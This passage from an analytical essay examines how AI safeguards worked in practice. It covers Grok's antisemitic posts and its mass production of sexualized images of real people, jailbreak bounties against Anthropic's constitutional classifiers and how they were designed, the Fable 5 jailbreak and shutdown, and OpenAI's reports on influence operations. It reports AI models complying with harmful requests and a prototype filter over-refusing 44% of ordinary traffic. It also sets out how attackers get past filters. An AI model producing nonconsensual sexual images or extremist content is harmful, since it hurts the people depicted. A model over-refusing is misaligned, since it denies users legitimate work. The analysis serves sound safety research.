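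The timing suggests that instructions can undo much of a chatbot's restraint within hours, but two changes came a few days apart, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The recovery is also hard to interpret. The first part of the fix was to stop Grok from replying, which would have ended the antisemitic posts whatever their cause. By the time Grok came back, xAI had changed its code and instructions and added a filter, and within days the company launched a new model, Grok 4. The available accounts describe individual posts and don't give the rate of antisemitic replies before, during and after the update.

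xAI said the cause was independent of the language model underneath. It also left the private version of Grok running while it froze the account on X, which fits that explanation. Musk gave a less reassuring one. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political behavior through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

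Both accounts could be partly right. The new instructions probably set off the posts, since the model had not changed overnight. But a model with firmer training might have been given the same instructions and the same extremist posts without praising Hitler. Musk complained on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", a weakness similar to that of InstructGPT, which also wrote biased text when asked. One way to test how much Grok's training mattered would be to give another company's model the same instructions and posts. Without such a test, the episode is evidence about the effect of instructions and only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

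### Sexualized images of real people

The third episode is the largest and the best measured. It began with a feature that already had few safeguards. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" on Grok's own website that could produce nudity. During December, X users increasingly replied to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the person shown, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European research group, notes that plain requests worked and users didn't need to trick the system.

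The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards. The flood of images therefore can't be compared with an earlier, well-protected period. Only the second half of a withdrawal design is possible, which is to check whether such images decrease after a company adds safeguards.

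On December 31, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a report for *The New York Times*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until January 8. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days. Three groups examined what the images showed.

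| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 | December 25 – January 1 |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
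| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | None |

All three used AI models to sort the images, but they counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, counted 12,995 sexualized images in its sample and extrapolated from that to the full set of about 4.6 million images.

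The center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the uncertainty. In *Grok Unleashed*, the report behind AI Forensics' first figures, Bouchaud (2026) checked a subset by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

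None of these estimates measures how many images were made without consent, and some people, like Musk, shared pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that when people called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to another person's post 97.5% of the time. Although that figure covers all requests to Grok, not just those for images, it suggests that most of the people pictured had not asked for the images.

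The harm is also easier to establish here than with most chatbot answers. Grok published the images, often under the victim's own post, so they had already done harm before anyone could count them. "I didn't give you my permission", one woman wrote on January 5 about an image of herself.

The objection that people would have used other tools instead is also weaker here than usual. Tools for making fake nudes already existed, but Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable, but most of the people who used Grok this way probably hadn't been doing the same thing elsewhere.

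Lax safeguards allowed Grok to produce sexualized images, but they don't explain the sudden rise. Most likely, publicity led far more people to ask for images. If AI Forensics' 53% applied to the nine days before Musk's post, Grok had already produced roughly 165,000 images of people in minimal attire in that period. Its total image output then grew about fourteenfold, while the sexualized share stayed somewhere around half.

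### The restrictions on X

X first limited image generation to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to January 8, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that Grok told users on January 9 that they needed a subscription. On January 14, X announced it would also stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

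AI Forensics has the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. Around half of the images in its first sample showed people in minimal attire, and by January 13 and 14 the share had fallen below 10%. The number of such images must have fallen by a larger proportion than the share did, because Grok was also producing fewer images overall. Verified users had accounted for 22% of generations before the paywall. If they had kept generating images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the two changes together would have cut the number of minimal-attire images by at least 96%.

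The share had already fallen when X announced its ban on revealing images, so the improvement began before the announcement. AI Forensics took the lower share as a sign that X had already added some safeguards. Subscribers may also have been more cautious because X had their payment details, and public criticism may have been making such requests less popular. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many requests users made and how many Grok refused, which can't be learned by counting the images Grok posted.

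Grok's response to continued requests is better evidence that the restrictions themselves worked. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. This looks like the sort of rote rule that Yudkowsky ridiculed, aimed at a garment rather than at the lack of consent. The rule was crude and easy to get around, but it probably spared many people because most users had been making simple requests.

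Grok's separate app and website offer a rough comparison, since X's restrictions didn't apply there. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Abuse therefore continued there even as the situation on X improved. The app isn't a proper control group, because it had different users, allowed more explicit material from the start, and may have drawn some people from X.

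Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test of Grok. Nine reporters gave it photos of themselves and each other wearing clothes and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often saying that the person pictured did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. In 17 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person.

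The compliance rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be due to chance. X and xAI didn't say whether they had changed anything in between. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers. Rival chatbots refused all of the reporters' requests, which suggests that the safeguards were technically feasible.

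None of this isolates the effect of fine-tuning. If the X account and the app used the same image model, retraining it would probably have changed both, so the difference between them suggests filters, instructions or limits on the feature. Training the model to refuse such edits might have prevented so many of them from being made. Rival products' refusals are consistent with this, but those products also have filters.

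### Regulators' responses

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal case a week later. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X and its users faced all this official pressure within a few weeks, so the effect of any one restriction is hard to isolate.

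On June 11, Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law, the first finding of wrongdoing that any of these regulators published, according to the dates in their documents. The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026) reports that the commissioner acknowledged new limits on editing pictures of real people and a promise to look for abuse proactively. The commissioner said the changes didn't go far enough, but can't impose fines. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a later *WIRED* investigation found sexual images of famous women still publicly available on Grok. xAI removed the images *WIRED* found.

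According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned its own test of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts its researchers controlled. As of October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no provisional findings on illegal images. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

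The European case was also still open on December 3, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

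## Anthropic's classifiers against paid attackers

X's restrictions on Grok mainly had to stop simple requests. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has built filters to stop people who keep rephrasing and disguising requests for detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has paid outsiders to try to break these filters.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters added to a model that has already had safety fine-tuning, so their success isn't evidence that fine-tuning alone works. But Anthropic also ran some of the same attacks against Claude without the filters, which gives an idea of how well the model resists them with its training alone.

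### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes the filters. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in larger amounts. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filters would block too many harmless questions.

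A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary requests collected from contractors, then trains language models on the whole set to separate harmful from harmless text. This is also fine-tuning, but it changes only the filters, not the model that talks to users. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can write new rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

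One filter checks the user's prompt. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. During training, the estimate after token $t$ is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\,\max_{\tau \le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_t$ is the filter's raw score at that token and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose the probabilities at three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The estimate at the third token is 0.2 when $\omega = 0$ and 0.7 when $\omega = 1$. Using each token's own score keeps the early training stable. Using the highest score so far matches how the filter works in practice, since a single false alarm ends a harmless answer.

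### The invited bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, in which outsiders earn money for reporting flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the active participants spent 4,720 hours on it over two months, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Anthropic offered participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions about weapons. A grading program passed an answer if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was built, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

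Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports got passing answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total because it offered partial payment for partial success.

The contest made the filters look weaker than they were because the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading program, and many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggested. But an answer earned the full reward at half the detail, so participants had little reason to seek more, which made the filters look stronger.

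One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an engineering mistake that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is fair when judging the classifier alone, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype's main fault was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could stop skilled people from finding a universal jailbreak, but refusing that much traffic would have made the product almost useless.

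### A version people could use

Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The company greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and made the filters from a smaller model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them with only its own safety training, and to 4.4% with the filters added. The grading was fairly strict on the filters, since an answer could count as harmful even if it covered only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer.

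The filters increased compute use by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The small overall rise also depends on the narrow set of rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method to cover all four kinds of weapon, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

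### What Claude's own training blocked

Before running the automated test, Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training, so nearly all of the remaining prompts should have worked on such a model. Claude's safety training blocked 14% of them.

They also replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the invited bounty against several versions of the system.

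| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model, and the two filters stopped nearly all of the rest. Few attacks worked even on the unprotected model, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what the graders wanted.

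These results are among the least favorable to fine-tuning, and they support Yudkowsky's warning about determined attackers. But they don't show that the training was nearly worthless. The bounty participants were attacking a model that already had this training, so they had no reason to send plain requests it would have refused, and instead sent attacks they thought might get past it.

The models in these tests also date from 2024. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that training can now block far more jailbreaks, although the prompts were different. Anthropic's filters cover a narrow set of dangers, which doesn't include harassment or bad answers to people who are suicidal.

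### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to pass eight successive levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who failed it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's method borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the other questions. Anthropic paid the four entrants a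 total of $55,000.

Participants in this contest spent about as much time as those in the invited bounty, but they broke the system. One likely reason is that the earlier prototype had refused so much. The attackers' only complete success came in the open contest, so it would be wrong to combine the two contests and report that the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so anything participants learned early on still worked at the end. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who kept setting off the filters and retrain the filters after finding a weakness.

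### From one attempt to fifty

A success rate of 4.4% sounds low, but a serious attacker won't stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 4.4% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 36% after 10 attempts and 89% after 50. Without the filters, at 86% per attempt, it is 98% after two. On this calculation, a request that almost always works without the filters would take about an afternoon of repeated attempts with them.

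Real attempts are not independent. The 4.4% is an average over many kinds of attack, and some may work far more often than others. In the extreme case, 4.4% of attacks always succeed and the rest always fail. Someone who picks one attack at random and tries it 50 times then has a 4.4% chance of success, because repeating it adds nothing, while someone who tries 50 different attacks still has about an 89% chance. People also learn from their failures, and anyone who finds an attack that works can reuse it or share it.

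Making a weapon usually takes more than one answer, which helps the defender. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure taken from their most successful participant. If the project needed ten detailed answers and partial ones were useless, the chance of getting them all would be $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. This also assumes that the steps are independent, and the calculation wouldn't apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, who could get an answer at every step. Anthropic therefore offers its largest rewards for universal jailbreaks.

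Account bans matter because each blocked attempt also alerts the company. If Anthropic banned accounts after five blocked attempts, for example, an attacker with a 4.4% chance of success per attempt would have about a 20% chance of at least one success before losing the account, and 50 blocked attempts would use up ten accounts. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open a new account and on whether the company notices the attempts its filters missed. Anthropic says it looks for these afterward with more powerful classifiers.

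### Reading both sides of a conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) launched another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased filters. The target was first Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid testers of both models found four attacks on the older type of filter that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find one.

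The older filters judged the prompt and the answer separately, on the assumption that a dangerous exchange would look dangerous in at least one of them. Attackers had learned to exploit this. Anthropic questioned the assumption and replaced the input filter with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, rather than only training the existing filters to recognize the new attacks. This resembles what Yudkowsky meant by the harder half of the security mindset, although Anthropic did it only after people had broken the earlier version.

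The new "exchange classifier" roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic reduced the compute by using two stages. A first classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Anthropic can make the first stage very sensitive because a false alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

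In the final version, the first stage is a probe. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next word. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

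The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 gives its own score. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe's success also fits findings from small open models that a language model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Activations can therefore reveal a dangerous exchange even when a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals.

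### Results for the newer filters

The table compares the four systems in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. A high-risk flaw is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions. Compute is relative to the older filters, not to Claude itself.

| System | Model protected | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Compute |
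|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries. Nearly all of the refused queries were presumably harmless. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

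The fall in cost is very large, and there is little reason to doubt it. Refusals fell by about a third in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, from 0.073% with the older filters to 0.05%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it uses a starting rate of 0.38%, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in the earlier study.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also thin, because it depends on testers finding only one high-risk flaw in 198,000 queries. At the older filters' rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers also faced different models and, in the later rounds, different questions and payments.

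A model may still give poor answers after a successful jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam under two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Many of the answers would therefore be wrong for someone relying on them to make a weapon. The researchers found this less reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability even less.

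### Government testers and Amazon

In the bounty for the two-stage system without the probe, no attack got detailed answers to every question. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore decent evidence that a system resists hobbyists and freelancers with a few dozen hours, but much weaker evidence that it resists a well-equipped team.

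Government testers at the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also found serious flaws in early versions of the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, one of several weaknesses let an attacker bypass detection entirely. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying problem in place. Anthropic had given the testers access so that it could fix what they found, and this account of their work comes from Anthropic.

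On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks as well as biological weapons. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Unlike earlier models, Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model.

Within three days, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers could get past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the researchers had accessed abilities that threatened national security. The government issued an export control order, and on June 12 Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, went offline for every user. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier designed to block the technique Amazon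 had reported, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and called Amazon's discovery "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted at the time. The bounty result and Amazon's report can both be accurate. Testing for universal jailbreaks makes sense when an attacker needs many detailed answers, as in making a chemical weapon. In hacking, one answer may be enough to do damage, so a bounty only for universal jailbreaks can miss the jailbreaks that matter most.

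Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale of jailbreak severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the companies also want a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", and that a new HackerOne program accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

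The shutdown also blocked every legitimate user of Fable 5 for 19 days. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports warnings from cybersecurity experts that the shutdown could backfire, because people who defend computer systems use the same abilities as attackers.

### Missing filters and delayed releases

The results of all these tests apply only when the filters are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the report that its filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' chats from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but any who did would only have had to get the model to answer, without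 also needing a jailbreak to get past the filters.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them.

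A filter that is good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next even if it misses the same share of attacks, because each answer that gets through is more useful to the attacker. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches and called such delays costly. This is some evidence that Anthropic treats the tests as a real condition for release, although the company sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

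Separately from the pause, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment more broadly. Both delays appear in the same essay, and some coverage conflated them. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

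## What companies' misuse reports show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on fraudsters, hackers, government propagandists and other users who, unlike the people who attacked Anthropic's filters for prize money, intended to harm someone. These reports are the best public source on what real offenders ask chatbots for, what they get and what they do with it. The companies choose which cases to describe, so the reports can show how a safeguard worked or failed in one operation, but not how often safeguards succeed.

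### How the reports are made

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles misuse. An investigation may start with an alert from a detection tool, a referral from enforcement staff, a tip from an outside partner or public information. Investigators review the accounts' activity to learn what the users were doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares some findings with governments and other companies.

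Companies make only some misuse cases public. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

OpenAI works in much the same way. One investigation in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) began with a lead from Meta about a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics. The investigators searched the web for text the model had produced and found one of the articles on a Ghanaian news site, where someone had deleted the long dashes from ChatGPT's draft and left the text garbled. A match like this connects a conversation to a real-world event, which tests with artificial prompts can't do.

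Much of the other evidence is what offenders typed into the chatbot, and they have reasons to exaggerate. Many used it to write progress reports for their bosses. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a fairly high impact rating to a Russian-linked operation called Stop News, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organizations. OpenAI (2025) later found the partnerships were probably fictional. By August 2025 the X account at the center of the operation's African campaign had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

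### OpenAI's reports from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI rates covert influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads. Category 1 means activity on one platform that reaches nobody outside the operation, Category 3 means it has reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means mainstream media have picked it up. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) covers an early report from May 2024, in which none of the five operations scored above 2.

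OpenAI soon added scams and hacking to its reports. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted more than 40 networks. It repeatedly found that attackers used AI to speed up methods they already had and did not gain new abilities from it. OpenAI published the latest report in the series, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on October 8, 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI again concluded that the operations closely resembled those from before AI. OpenAI had by then exposed 30 covert influence operations.

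The table shows how OpenAI rated the influence operations in its first report on them and in its four reports from 2026.

| Report | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Political posts and comments | 2 or lower |
| February 2026 | Defense of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Comments and short articles | Low 4 |
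| February 2026 | Russian-linked articles on African politics | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Content for Rybar, a Russian network | Posts in several languages | High 3 |
| June 2026 | Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | A supposed think tank promoted from Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports | 5 |
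| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | Polishing and pitching articles | 4 |

The highest ratings have risen since 2024, but they describe the whole operation, not ChatGPT's part in it, and the two can differ, as the Category 5 case shows. The Russian operators reported sending Peruvian schools a forged email from an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Polish media covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that this response made it the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found.

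The operators mostly used ChatGPT to report their activities to their superiors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see them using its models to make campaign material. They did use ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk notes, and some of these circulated online. But even if the model had refused every request for propaganda, most of the operation would have remained intact.

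Similarly, in the August case, the operators behind the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank, used ChatGPT to write posts that linked to its website. The articles on the site came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles linked to named experts were copies of other people's work.

One case in the February report is close to an experiment on how much a post's text affects its reach. A user working for the Rybar network asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and six X accounts each published one. The most successful post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The same model wrote all the posts from the same prompt, so the size of the audience probably depended mainly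 on who posted them. If that is typical, refusing to write such posts prevents little harm, because people with that many followers can get posts written another way.

The Iranian case suggests the opposite. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and to write to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found that roughly a dozen outlets had published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies influence operations, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier. Fluent English matters more when an editor has to accept the text than when operators post it from their own accounts.

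### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

The February report also contains the clearest public example of what a determined user did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's six-part draft plan included spreading negative comments about her, sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing her of far-right sympathies and stirring up anger about American tariffs.

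ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags that the operation had launched. OpenAI's investigators found one of these hashtags in posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October.

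The refusal didn't prevent the campaign. OpenAI doesn't know how the operators finished their plan. The user's reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local computers, so another model may have helped. One Pixiv account posted five cartoons about Takaichi, four of them labeled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to have been made with OpenAI's models. But the user had written a detailed plan before asking for help, and may have continued without it.

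Very few people saw the results. By November 28, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular Pixiv image had 108. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so some posts may have disappeared before OpenAI looked.

The user's unit usually failed to reach people, so it would be wrong to credit ChatGPT's refusal for the Takaichi campaign's small audience. In one update, the unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Better advice from ChatGPT might have improved the campaign, but there is no way to tell by how much.

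Other parts of the Chinese effort were more harmful. The user described operators who filed thousands of false complaints against one dissident's posts, spread a fake obituary of another and posed as US immigration officials to frighten a third. ChatGPT had refused to plan an attack on a politician, but it helped edit reports about this kind of work, since editing an office document looked like a routine task.

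That help had an unintended benefit. Because ChatGPT edited the reports, OpenAI learned about an organization with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which the company then exposed. If the model had refused everything from the start, the user might have left before anyone noticed. OpenAI's monitoring produced this benefit, not safety fine-tuning.

### Harmless words with a dishonest purpose

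OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes in more detail which requests the models refused. The operators of a first group of accounts, probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, asked for comments saying that data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li.

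The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. But they wrote the comments about electricity, edited images to go with them, and produced code to automate logins to several social media accounts. The operators posted the comments on X while posing as ordinary Americans.

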